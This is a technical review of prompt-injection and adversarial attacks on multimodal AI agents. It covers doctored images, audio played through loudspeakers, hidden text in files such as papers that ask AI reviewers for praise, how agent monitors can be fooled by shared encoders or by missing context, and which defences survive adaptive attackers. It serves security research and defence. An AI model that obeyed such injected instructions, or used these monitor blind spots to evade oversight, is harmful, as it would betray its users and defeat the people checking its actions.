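In both studies, a person could usually have read the text. In the study by Ling and colleagues, ten volunteers rated the text 5 out of 5 for legibility when the object carrying it filled 13% of the picture, and the attack succeeded at least 72% of the time on the six models tested. When the object filled only 3%, legibility fell to 2 out of 5 and the success rate to between 0% and 38%. Success also fell when Chen and colleagues faded their text until it nearly matched the page. It dropped to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so very faint text may give an attacker much of the concealment that an embedding match would offer, without access to the model's internals.

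### Which threat is more pressing today

For agents built on closed models, visible text is the more pressing threat. It needs no surrogate model, works on models from several companies and survives being printed and photographed. Researchers have taken over agents with hidden pixel changes only when they had the agent's own model. Hidden changes are still a serious risk for anyone who runs an agent on a published model, because an attacker can download the same model and use it to prepare an image patch.

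There appears to be no public record of an attack on a working agent that used imperceptible changes to an image, but visible or readable injections are common. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of web pages for testing detectors, includes 32,187 examples built from injections found on live websites. The closest image cases also rely on text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on faint text in screenshots that the Comet browser processed, and on instructions that appear only after software shrinks a picture.

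The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that none have happened. An investigator who opened the screenshot after a strange action would see an ordinary picture and have little reason to test it for altered pixels. But attackers also have little reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works, so the lack of known incidents is consistent with the evidence from transfer experiments.

Hidden changes to an image could harm agents built on closed models even without injecting an instruction. Nie and colleagues made such models describe the wrong scene about three-quarters of the time. An agent that misidentifies a product could buy the wrong one, and the attacker would not need to make it output an exact string of tokens. Nie and colleagues tested descriptions and questions, not agents, so it is unknown how often such errors would lead to wrong actions.

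### What different monitors receive

Developers can add a monitor that checks each step before the agent carries it out. What the monitor can detect depends on whether and how it receives the screen. The table covers the case where an altered picture exactly matches a target in the agent's encoder but in no other encoder.

| What the monitor receives | Target is a picture of a written instruction | Target is another harmless scene |
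|---|---|---|
| The screen, through the agent's encoder | An instruction, which the monitor may flag or follow | The same wrong scene that the agent receives |
| The screen, through a different encoder | A harmless picture, followed by an unexplained action | The true scene, followed by an action that may not fit it |
| Only the user's request and the action | An action that may not fit the request | An action that probably fits the request |

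These entries are inferences from the g(f(x)) argument. Experiments have tested parts of them, mostly with visible text.

### Sharing the agent's encoder

A monitor that uses the same image encoder as the agent should flag a harmless-looking screen whose embedding matches that of a picture of an injected instruction, if it can recognise such instructions. The same applies to a content filter with a shared encoder.

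Sharing an encoder becomes a weakness when an image is altered to match a harmless one. Suppose a user asks for a red kettle, and a seller has altered a photograph of a blue kettle so that its embedding matches that of a red kettle. The agent buys the blue kettle. A monitor with the same encoder also processes the photograph as a red kettle, so it finds that the purchase fits the request. Adding more monitors with that encoder would not help, because they would all make the same mistake.

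A monitor that reads an injected instruction might also obey it. The best evidence on this comes from text. *BrowseSafe++* found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection when carrying out a task. A second copy of the agent's model, used only to look for injections, could therefore catch some attacks that the agent obeys. This has not been tested with altered pictures.

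Patches like those of Aichberger and colleagues, by contrast, have no target picture. The monitor receives the same embedding as the agent, but that embedding does not necessarily contain an instruction that another language model could read. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images usually failed on other models with the same encoder. So the patch would probably not take over a monitor with a different language model, but the monitor might not detect the attack either.

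If the monitor is an exact copy of the agent's model, the patch might take it over as well, though this has not been tested. The patches worked with requests they had not been made for, but the agent's general instructions were always the same, and a monitor's would be different. If the patch made the monitor write a malicious program instead of answering "allow" or "block", the surrounding software could still stop the action by treating any unexpected answer as a block.

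Sharing an encoder is also not enough if the monitor gets a different version of the picture. Logs often store compressed or shrunken screenshots. In one set of tests by Yang and colleagues, compressing the altered pictures cut the attack's success from at least 90% to between 6% and 13% on five models. A monitor that receives a compressed copy may process a harmless picture while the agent processes the original as a harmful instruction. For pictures that reveal text only when shrunk, the monitor needs the same shrunken version that the agent's model receives.

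### Using a different encoder

A monitor that uses a different encoder from the agent's will usually process the image as what it appears to be, as a human reviewer would. If it sees only the image, it has little evidence of an attack. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and Xu (2025) tested prompt injection detectors for web agents. Some detectors caught explicit instructions or visible alterations with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed when the alterations were imperceptible or the attack contained no explicit instruction.

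Such a monitor has more to work with if it also receives the agent's next action. An agent that opens a command window after looking at a photograph of a lake has done something that the lake does not explain. The idea is plausible, but the detectors' results do not test it. The monitor would need to know how often agents do odd things for innocent reasons, such as closing an advertisement or recovering from a wrong click. False alarms add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly stopped 1% of steps, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt

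1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of harmless tasks with 50 steps. A developer would have to make the monitor more lenient or have people review a great many alarms.

An explanation from the agent would help, since a monitor could compare it with the screen. If the agent wrote that it was buying a red kettle, a monitor with a different encoder could notice that the kettle was blue. But an attacker can try to make the agent act without an explanation. In the OpenClaw simulation, Chen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the model produced the tool call and nothing else, so that people in the chat channel would see no message.

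### Checking only the actions

Aichberger and colleagues propose, but did not test, a monitor that receives only the user's request and the agent's next actions. Because the monitor doesn't receive the image, the image can influence its verdict only by changing those actions. For example, if the user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent tries to run a program that fills the computer's memory, the monitor could block that action because it doesn't fit the request, without having to identify what caused it.

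The protection is incomplete because the agent writes the action. An attacker who controls the agent's output could put text addressed to the monitor in a message or a file name. This is also an inference, but it follows from how the information flows.

The larger problem is that a monitor that cannot see the screen gives the same verdict whenever the request and action are the same, even if the action is right for one screen and wrong for another. Many agents also choose where to click by screen coordinates, and a monitor that receives only a pair of numbers cannot tell whether the agent is about to close a window or confirm a payment.

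A harmful action can look normal in shopping tasks. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents that had to choose from a list, for example the cheapest product or the best-rated hotel. The attacks changed only titles and pictures on the screen, sometimes without adding text. In one result for commercial apps, these changes steered agents to the attacker's choice in 45.8% of cases. The share of tasks in which the agent made any choice rose from 42.0% to 72.4%. A monitor that checked only whether agents finished their tasks would have recorded an improvement.

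A screenshot can also lack the context needed to recognise an attack. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built web pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again. The pop-up's text was harmless, and every encoder could read it correctly. The danger was the button's destination, which was in the page's code but not in the screenshot. The researchers tested 10 defences for agents that receive only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. These included detectors that examine the screen, guards that compare each proposed action with the user's task, and warnings in the agent's instructions. When the researchers adapted the pop-ups to each defence, the agents still entered text on a fake sign-in page, granted a permission or downloaded a file about 92% of the time on average.

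The average suggests that a monitor needs some information from outside the picture, though it does not show how well each kind of monitor did, and the study excluded changes to individual pixels. To judge whether an attack had succeeded, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used page addresses, the agent's actions and the website's own records, none of which depend on an encoder. A monitor could check the destination of a link before the agent follows it, or watch for changes to a settings file such as OpenClaw's. These checks would work equally well whether the cause was a visible pop-up or an altered photograph, but they would miss harms that leave no such trace, such as the purchase of a blue kettle.

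## Does the same thing happen with audio, text and files?

A digital recording of speech usually has 16,000 numbers, called samples, for each second of sound. Each sample lies between −1 and 1 and gives the air pressure at one moment. Changing every sample by 0.001 still leaves a valid recording that sounds almost the same. Researchers can therefore make small, continuous changes to audio, as they can to images, and use the same gradient search.

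Zhang and colleagues altered 100 recordings so that their embeddings in ImageBind would match randomly chosen labels.

| Recordings | Average similarity to the label | Share given that label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct label | 0.11 | 23% |
| Unaltered, wrong label | 0.01 | 1% |
| Altered, budget 0.005, wrong label | 0.11 | 13% |
| Altered, budget 0.01, wrong label | 0.28 | 67% |
| Altered, budget 0.05, wrong label | 0.78 | 100% |

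True pairs of sounds and captions score low, probably because ImageBind's developers trained it on sounds with images and on images with captions, but never on sounds with captions. The link between sounds and words emerged from those two kinds of training pairs. With a budget of 0.05, a forged pair was about seven times as close as a true one.

These budgets measure changes to a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment, rather than to a recording that someone could play. ImageBind's audio encoder takes a spectrogram as input, and Zhang and colleagues altered it directly. An attacker would still have to find a sound that produces the altered spectrogram. With AudioCLIP, they altered the recordings' audio samples, and 93% of the recordings got the intended label at a budget of 0.005.

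Some audio encoders, unlike ImageBind's, output more numbers than they take in. The encoder in Qwen2-Audio, an open speech model, turns 30 seconds of sound (480,000 samples) into 750 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, or 960,000 numbers. Counting dimensions gives no reason to expect exact matches in this case, yet attacks on Qwen2-Audio work well. They seem to depend more on the encoder's sensitivity to faint changes than on a loss of dimensions.

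### Instructions in sound

Geng and colleagues used their *Con Instruction* method to make sound clips that matched whole harmful instructions in Qwen-Audio, an earlier version of the model. Given only the clips, Qwen-Audio recognised 84.6% of the AdvBench instructions and carried out 61.4%, compared with 1.2% when the same instructions were typed. Adding typed text that did not name the harmful topic raised the clips' success rate to as much as 76.2%. Like the images, the clips began as random noise and would not pass for ordinary speech or music.

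Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied an attacker who alters a recording, such as a podcast or a meeting, that somebody else will later ask a model about. The attacker does not know what the question will be. The researchers targeted the model's output because they expected the modality gap to defeat an embedding match. Across 13 open speech models, average success rates on new questions ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the attacker's goal. The goals included making the model refuse ordinary requests, pass on a malicious link or send the user's calendar to a stranger.

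They then tried the recordings on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Two run models with published counterparts, and recordings made on the counterparts succeeded 52% to 98% of the time. The third, Voxtral Small, has the same audio encoder as the model used to make the recordings but a different language model. Its attack success rate ranged from 14% for malicious links to 65% for refusals. The researchers tested only recordings that had already worked on the open models, so all these rates are somewhat inflated. Even so, the recordings transferred better between models with the same encoder than Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images did. One reason may be that the two Voxtral models come from the same developer.

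### What listeners hear

Chen, Wang and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, but they tested this only with formulas. They shaped the changes to resemble a room's echo and reported a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 decibels for speech, so the recording had roughly 800 times the power of the change. However, they compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had a natural echo. The ratio therefore doesn't count the echo itself, which a listener who knew the original might well notice.

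*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) did test its altered audio on human listeners. It altered harmless spoken phrases, such as a question about the weather, until a model gave a harmful answer. The changes could reach a fifth of the largest possible sample value. Five people who did not know what to expect wrote down or identified the phrase correctly in all 330 trials. By the strictest of three criteria, the attack succeeded on an average of 71% of 23 AdvBench requests across five open models to which the researchers had full access.

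The listeners were asked only to identify the words, so the test didn't measure whether they noticed anything wrong. According to the paper, the distortion may be noticeable. The 66 clips also contained only two phrases, so people may have learned to expect them. The result is still troubling for anyone who reviews transcripts, because a correct transcript of one of these clips would contain only the harmless phrase.

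The attacker can also simply add quiet speech to a recording, like drawing faint text on a picture. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested this with videos on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and asked 16 people whether they noticed a second voice.

| Volume of the added speech | Ratings in which people noticed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | 18.3% |
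| 0.05 | 22.7% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 54.7% |

The model often gave the attacker's answer by mistake even with the speech muted, so speech that most people missed raised the rate of that answer by less than four percentage points. Ordinary speech cannot easily be both effective and hidden. Optimised changes might do better, but this experiment did not test them.

### Playing the sound through the air

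A sound that only works as a file is a smaller threat than one that works from a loudspeaker in a café. Air and walls change a sound before it reaches a microphone. If x is the sound played, the microphone records approximately

y(t) = Σ r(k) x(t − k) + n(t), summed over k ≥ 0,

where n is background noise and r describes the room: r(0) is the strength of the direct sound, and later values are the strengths of its echoes. An alteration tuned to the exact samples of x may not survive this. Researchers therefore make the alteration work for many simulated rooms or distortions at once.

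In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played four seconds of optimised noise from a laptop and recorded it with a phone. Given the recording, Qwen2-Audio produced the attacker's phrase, "Hey Qwen", in all ten of its outputs. Noise made without simulated distortions never worked. The phrase stood in for the words that wake a voice assistant, but the researchers did not test a real assistant. They describe the noise as stealthy but report no listening test. It would probably be audible, because it could reach a tenth of the largest possible sample value and had no speech to cover it, though people might take it for a faulty speaker.

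*AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed test. One loudspeaker played a user's ordinary question, and immediately afterwards another played an altered clip meant to make the model give a fixed, rude refusal. The table shows the range of results across eight open speech models.

| Distance to the microphone | Share of attempts that worked | Clips that worked at least once in ten attempts |
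|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

In these clips, a voice openly told the model to give the rude reply, so anyone in the room would have heard it. Chen, Song and colleagues also made concealed clips from music and sound effects, and 30 listeners judged that about 90% of those contained no instruction. The open clips still worked when played through the air, but the concealed ones were never tested that way, so the results don't show that a concealed clip can survive playback.

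Clips made on open models and given to OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio without playback never got it to comply with a harmful request. Clips meant to produce the rude reply worked at least once in ten attempts in 13% to 34% of cases, depending on which open model was used to make them. As with images, attacks that change a permitted answer transfer more easily than attacks that overcome a refusal.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) comes closest to testing playback and concealment together. It hid injected audio behind the user's own speech and background sounds, indoors and outdoors, and collected 600 judgments from 20 volunteers. Some versions of the attack were hard to notice or understand but still changed what an agent did. All the volunteers came from the researchers' own laboratory. A busy user might notice even less than people taking part in an experiment.

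These playback experiments all targeted the model's output rather than an embedding match. They show how far a small change in sound can steer a model, but not whether a sound made to match an embedding would still match it after being played in a room.

### Why text is harder to alter

SpeechGPT was much more resistant than the other 12 models that Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked. The attack produced the intended behaviour 15% to 42% of the time, compared with an average of over 90% for the others. SpeechGPT first converts sound into a sequence of tokens from a set of only 1,000. The researchers attribute its resistance to this small number, since two other models that convert sound into tokens, but from sets of more than 16,300, were as vulnerable as the rest. A change in the sound affects models of this kind only if it is large enough to turn one token into another.

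Typed text is made of discrete tokens. An attacker can use the gradient to guess which replacement token might bring an embedding closer to its target, but the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The guess is often wrong, so the attacker has to test many candidates. Readers can also see every replacement, and a sentence about strawberries is soon no longer about strawberries.

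### Different prompts, different hidden states

Exact matches between typed prompts may not exist at all. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a theorem about the hidden state at a prompt's last token, which is the list of numbers from which a language model predicts the next token. Write r(s) for the hidden state that prompt s produces. The theorem states that, with probability 1,

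r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s ≠ s′.

It applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design of a chatbot's language model, under these assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- Every component is a real-analytic function, which means roughly that it is smooth, with no corners or jumps.
- The developers choose the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution.
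- They train the model for a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b, and one prompt produces the hidden state 2a + b while another produces 5a. The two states are equal only if b = 3a. That equation describes a line in the plane of possible weights, and a randomly chosen point has probability zero of landing exactly on that line.

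In a real model, the squared distance between two hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing, for any two different prompts, weights that give them different hidden states. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that produce a match for any pair still form a set with no volume. They also show that a training step cannot turn a region with volume into a set without any, so training does not create matches either.

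They also searched for prompts with matching hidden states in models from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. They counted two states as equal if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. They again found no matches, including among more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3. In a separate test, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small.

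### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers. If each is stored in 16 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes nearly 17 bits, so there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than states, and some of those prompts must share a state. A search through 5 billion pairs would be extremely unlikely to find such a match, so this is consistent with the experiments.

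Near matches are a more practical concern. The theorem guarantees only that two states differ, and a tiny difference may have no effect on the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues did not use a search designed to bring the states of two unrelated prompts together, so an attacker might find closer pairs than they did.

Many systems also discard information in ways the theorem does not cover. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. If software cuts longer captions to fit, two captions that differ only after the cut have identical embeddings. Other text encoders average the vectors of all the tokens, and different sets of vectors can have the same average, just as 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2.

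Nikolaou and colleagues leave multimodal models as an open problem. The dimension-counting argument guarantees exact matches only if pixel values can be any real numbers. Digital pictures are finite in number, so a theorem like theirs might hold for them. But it would offer little protection, because the altered strawberry pictures in ImageBind did not need an exact match to get the wrong label. Their existing theorem covers only sequences of tokens, and a projection layer can give the language model vectors that correspond to no token, so the theorem does not rule out a picture that has the same effect as a typed instruction.

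### Unrelated texts with similar scores

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), Song, Rush and Shmatikov constructed texts that were unrelated to a given text but that language models scored as similar to it. These texts misled models that detect paraphrases, rank search results, suggest replies and choose sentences for summaries. Adding one to an irrelevant document could move the document from about 1,000th place in a search to the top three.

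This is compatible with the theorem because a search model reduces a query and a document to a single score, and two documents can get the same score even if every hidden state behind the scores is different. A semantic collision depends on how the model uses information, which is a separate question from whether the information survives, the subject of the theorem.

A reader is more likely to notice something wrong with these texts than with altered pictures, because many of the texts are nonsense. However, the researchers also made some that read more naturally and passed a filter for improbable text. Zhang and colleagues add that the attacker could not choose both texts freely, whereas an attacker working with a picture and a phrase can choose both. A person would see that such a document is irrelevant, but that helps only if someone reads it before the search engine ranks it.

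### When the person and the model receive different data

In an embedding match, the person and the model receive the same data but interpret it differently. Files can cause a simpler problem, in which the person and the model receive different data.

| Input | What the person sees or hears | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Large picture that software shrinks | The full-size picture | A small copy that may show something else |
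| Text with invisible characters | The visible characters | All the characters |
| PDF with white or tiny text | An apparently blank area | The hidden words |
| Document with an altered font | The shapes of some letters | The codes of other letters |
| Text that is too long | The whole text | The part before the cut |

Shrinking a picture can change its content because some methods use only a few of its pixels. If software shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels across to 500 by keeping one pixel from each 8 × 8 block, the small copy depends on only 1/64 of the original. Someone can therefore choose what the copy shows by changing only those pixels, and a person looking at the full-size picture still sees mostly the other 98%.

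The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Google's products in August 2025. Its researchers made pictures whose text became legible only after the software shrank them. In one test, they used one to make Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, send a user's calendar data to an outside address. The assistant had permission to use the calendar without asking, and the user never saw the shrunken copy. The researchers reported similar weaknesses in Gemini's web interface and in Google Assistant on Android phones.

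Hidden text in documents has already appeared outside research demonstrations. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions to AI reviewers in 17 academic papers from 14 institutions. The instructions asked for positive reviews and were hidden in white text or extremely small type. A human referee would see an ordinary paper, while a chatbot given the extracted text would also receive the request for praise.

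With altered fonts, by contrast, the text is visible but wrong. A font links each character's code to a shape. If a document's own font links the code for "a" to the shape of "e", a person reads "e" while software that extracts the text gets "a". Markwood and colleagues used such fonts in 2017 to mislead plagiarism checkers and search engines.

Something equivalent can happen with audio. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) tested commands played at near-ultrasonic pitches that people can hardly hear. In an earlier attack of this type, DolphinAttack (2017), distortion inside the microphone turned an inaudible signal back into ordinary speech, so the device recorded a spoken command.

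### Showing the reviewer what the model receives

Let p stand for everything that software does to a file before the encoder receives it, such as shrinking a picture or extracting text. The model's answer is then

g(f(p(x))).

In each of these file attacks, the person looks at x in an ordinary viewer while the model receives p(x). Showing the person p(x) removes the difference. The shrunken picture would show its hidden text, the text extracted from a PDF would include the request for a good review, and the microphone's recording would contain an audible command. Trail of Bits recommended showing people this kind of preview in any system that changes pictures before giving them to a model.

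The preview has to come from the last step before the encoder. If a system shows the user a small copy and then shrinks it again, the second shrinking can reveal something new. The preview also has to show everything the model receives and nothing else. Some systems process both the extracted text of a PDF and an image of each page, and a reviewer who checks only the page would miss any white text. LLaVA crops pictures to a square, so a reviewer who sees the whole picture might rely on a warning near the edge that the model never receives.

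A preview does not help with an embedding match, because the reviewer is already looking at p(x). The altered strawberry still looks like a strawberry after every preparatory step, and its meaning changes only inside f. Displaying f(p(x)) would show the reviewer only a list of 1,024 numbers. Another model could generate a picture from the list, as Zhang and colleagues did with altered embeddings, but the reviewer would then depend on that model's interpretation.

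## Which defences survive an attacker who knows about them?

A defender can try to destroy faint alterations to a picture before it reaches the encoder, most simply with JPEG compression. This divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, which removes much of the faint detail. When Zhang and colleagues compressed their altered photographs, the share that got the attacker's intended label fell from 100% to 5% with ImageBind and from 100% to 27% with AudioCLIP.

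But the researchers had made these photographs without allowing for compression. An attacker who knows about the compression step p can search for a change δ that brings f(p(x + δ)), rather than f(x + δ), close to f(t). The rounding makes this search harder, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded numbers unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation of JPEG during the search. After compression, the new photographs got the intended label 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

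Attacks designed to survive compression also worked without it, 72% of the time on ImageBind and 98% on AudioCLIP. An attacker who only suspects that a product compresses its images therefore loses little by preparing for it, so a defence has not really been tested until it has faced prepared attackers.

Compression weakened the matches. The compressed photographs had an average similarity of 0.40 to their labels in ImageBind, against 0.77 for photographs made in the same number of steps without compression. A similarity of 0.40 is still enough to change a label, but perhaps not enough to cause errors in other components.

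### Regenerating the picture and taking a vote

Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE) as the cleaning step, a network that compresses a picture into a short code, adds some randomness and rebuilds the picture from the code. Because it learned from ordinary pictures, it tends to lose patterns that ordinary pictures lack. The researchers rebuilt each picture ten times, ran the rest of the system on all ten versions, and took the most common answer.

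They tested this on the altered photographs that Zhang and colleagues released and likewise measured success by classifying images generated from the ImageBind embeddings.

| Cleaning step | Target recognised | Original subject recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 25% |
| Random shifting, turning and resizing | 0% | 32% |
| One VAE version | 0% | 22% |
| Vote over ten VAE versions | 0% | 43% |

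Compression kept out the attacker's label as well as the vote did, but the vote restored the right answer more often, at about the rate the system achieved on unaltered photographs with no cleaning (42%). Most of that gain seems to come from voting, since a single VAE version did slightly worse than JPEG. A vote over ten compressed or shifted copies might also have done well, but the comparison includes only single copies of these.

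Akbarian and colleagues also gave the attacker the VAE and let the search run through it for 3,000 steps. No altered picture reached their threshold of 0.8 similarity to the target, and most stayed below 0.19. Without the VAE, attacks usually reached 0.8 in under 1,000 steps. The threshold is stricter than necessary, because ordinary attacks succeeded at an average similarity of 0.52, but 0.19 is well below that too.

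The VAE result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a different search might succeed where this one failed. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the attack's failure partly to the VAE disrupting the gradients, and defences of that kind have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences relied on making gradients uninformative. Using better search methods, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

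The VAE adds 0.3 seconds to a process that takes about 18 seconds, but voting also requires running the rest of the system ten times. When the system wrote text descriptions instead of generating images, one version worked about as well as ten.

Regeneration can also remove things the user needs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image generator. It stopped every prompt injection they tried it on, but it garbled writing in the pictures. A model asked for the combined price of two bottles of wine gave the right answer, $249.98, without DiffPure, but answered $233.98 with it.

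Cleaning steps can be random, so that an attacker cannot know exactly what the encoder will receive. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that strong random changes to a picture raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of specially hardened models. Their attacker had access to the model's internals but did not know about the random changes. An attacker who knew about them could look for an alteration that works on average across many such changes, as audio researchers do with simulated rooms.

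### Adding noise to find altered pictures

A developer can also use random noise to detect altered pictures. Salman and colleagues added noise to a picture, had ImageBind label it with and without the noise, and treated a change of label as a sign of tampering. ImageBind still labelled ordinary photographs correctly with noise of standard deviation 0.3. But when the researchers altered photographs of a parachute to match a fish, noise of only 0.03 made ImageBind label most of them as parachutes again.

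The linear approximation explains part of this. Suppose ImageBind has to choose between labels a and b, whose embeddings are u and v. It chooses a if

m = f(x) · (u − v)

is positive. With noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value, this score becomes roughly normal, with mean m and standard deviation

s = σ ‖Jᵀ(u − v)‖,

where J is the Jacobian at x. Noise rarely changes the label if m is much larger than s. A matched picture has nearly the same embedding as its target, so its m is nearly the same. For it to be more sensitive, the embedding must change faster around it, which makes s larger. Salman and colleagues did find that J differs markedly between an original photograph and its matched version. They think this may play a part but have not established the cause.

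It can't be the whole cause. In this approximation the mean stays at m, so noise would change the label less than half the time, but the labels of most of the parachutes changed back. The matched picture probably sits in a small region of picture space surrounded by pictures that ImageBind labels as parachutes, and slight noise can push it out.

On the Imagenette photographs, the check was right every time at the three noise levels tested between 0.04 and 0.3. It was right half the time at 0.02, because so little noise changes no labels, and at 0.9, because so much noise changes nearly all of them. Imagenette's ten classes are easy to tell apart. With thousands of similar labels, harmless noise would change labels more often, and the check would give more false alarms.

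These results are for pictures made by the usual search, which does nothing to help a match withstand noise. An informed attacker could add random noise at each step of the search and keep only the changes that work despite it. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this would succeed. They tried a similar check, which compares a picture's embedding with those of slightly changed copies, such as blurred, flipped or compressed ones. In ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88 for unaltered photographs and 0.37 for altered ones. For photographs altered to survive JPEG compression, it was 0.78, and their scores overlapped with those of unaltered photographs, even though they had not been prepared for the other changes.

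An attacker may have to change the picture more to make a match survive noise, and a person might notice the larger change. Comparing labels does not stop a jailbreak image that keeps its ordinary label.

### Masking the most influential image tokens

Zhang, Ma and colleagues noticed that prompt injection images seem to depend on a few visual tokens. When they blanked out short runs of tokens one after another, most runs made no difference, but a few stopped the attack. Their defence looks for the tokens with the most influence and replaces them with zeros. It scores visual token eⱼ by

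sⱼ = ‖∇ ‖h‖ ‖,

where h is the model's last hidden state before it writes its first word, and the gradient is taken with respect to eⱼ. The score measures how strongly a small change to the token would affect the length of h. The method masks the top 5% of tokens, which would be about 29 of LLaVA's 576.

Against unprepared attackers, the defence cut the average success rate of one family of prompt injections from over 90% to under 2% on three open models. Zhang, Ma and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks of 1,000 steps each, using jailbreak images. One attack penalised reliance on the highest-scoring tokens, to spread the effect over more of the image. Another masked the top tokens at every step, so the search had to succeed without them.

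| Perturbation budget | No defence | Unprepared attack | Attack spread over more tokens | Attack with masking in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.73% | 0.91% | 4.55% | 19.09% |
| 64/256 | 68.18% | 0% | 26.36% | 31.82% |

The defence still blocks most of these attacks, but its results are no longer near-perfect. An attacker could probably do better with more steps or several attempts, although another method, which replaced the masking with a smooth approximation, failed even after 10,000 steps. Both budgets are larger than the usual 16/255.

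The masking somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Qwen2-VL's score fell from 62.3 to 56.8 on a general test, and its accuracy on questions about tiny objects fell from 67.62% to 61.75%. Masking added only about 0.2 seconds to each answer.

The attacks in these tests targeted the model's output. Masking is less promising against embedding matches because it works on the visual tokens, after the encoder. If the embeddings of x and t match exactly, the method gives their tokens the same scores and masks the same ones, so the model receives identical input. The model would still identify sheep in a photograph of a field of sheep after 5% of the tokens were masked, and it would do the same with a picture altered to match that photograph.

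### Training the encoder on altered pictures

Changing the encoder can remove the match itself. In adversarial training, developers attack a network while they train it, and adjust it to give the right result anyway. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied this to CLIP's image encoder. For each training picture x, they looked for the altered version z, within a budget ε, whose embedding lay farthest from the embedding that the original CLIP gives to x. They then adjusted the new encoder f to reduce that distance:

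L(x) = max ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖², over all z within ε of x,

where f₀ is the original CLIP. Suppose that training succeeds so well that no allowed change to x moves its embedding by more than γ. Then, for any target t,

‖f(z) − f(t)‖ ≥ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖ − γ,

so an altered picture cannot come close to a target that is much farther than γ from the original.

The objective also keeps the new embeddings of unaltered pictures close to the old ones, so developers can put the new encoder into an existing LLaVA without retraining anything else. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to assign altered pictures to the right ImageNet classes, which distorted its embeddings of everything else. The new training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

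The table gives LLaVA-1.5's average score on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. The scores are on different scales, so the averages are not percentages.

| Encoder | Ordinary pictures | Altered by up to 2/255 | Altered by up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| New method, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
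| New method, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

These tests are adaptive because the attacker had the new encoder's internals and altered the pictures to defeat it. The improvement is large, but even the best encoder lost more than half of its score to changes of 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues report much better protection against attacks that aim at a chosen output. In one example, an altered street scene made the original LLaVA direct the user to a web link, while LLaVA with the new encoder described the street. They conclude that attackers can no longer secretly manipulate users in this way, but their evidence covers only changes of up to 4/255, and many attacks on closed models use 16/255.

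Adversarial training reduces performance on some tasks more than others. With the encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA's score on questions about text in pictures fell by about a quarter, from 37.1 to 27.6, while its score on general questions fell by less than a tenth. Zhang and colleagues expected adversarial training to damage multi-modal embeddings badly, since some kinds of data in them are sparse and only indirectly linked. CLIP was damaged less than they expected, but it handles only images and text.

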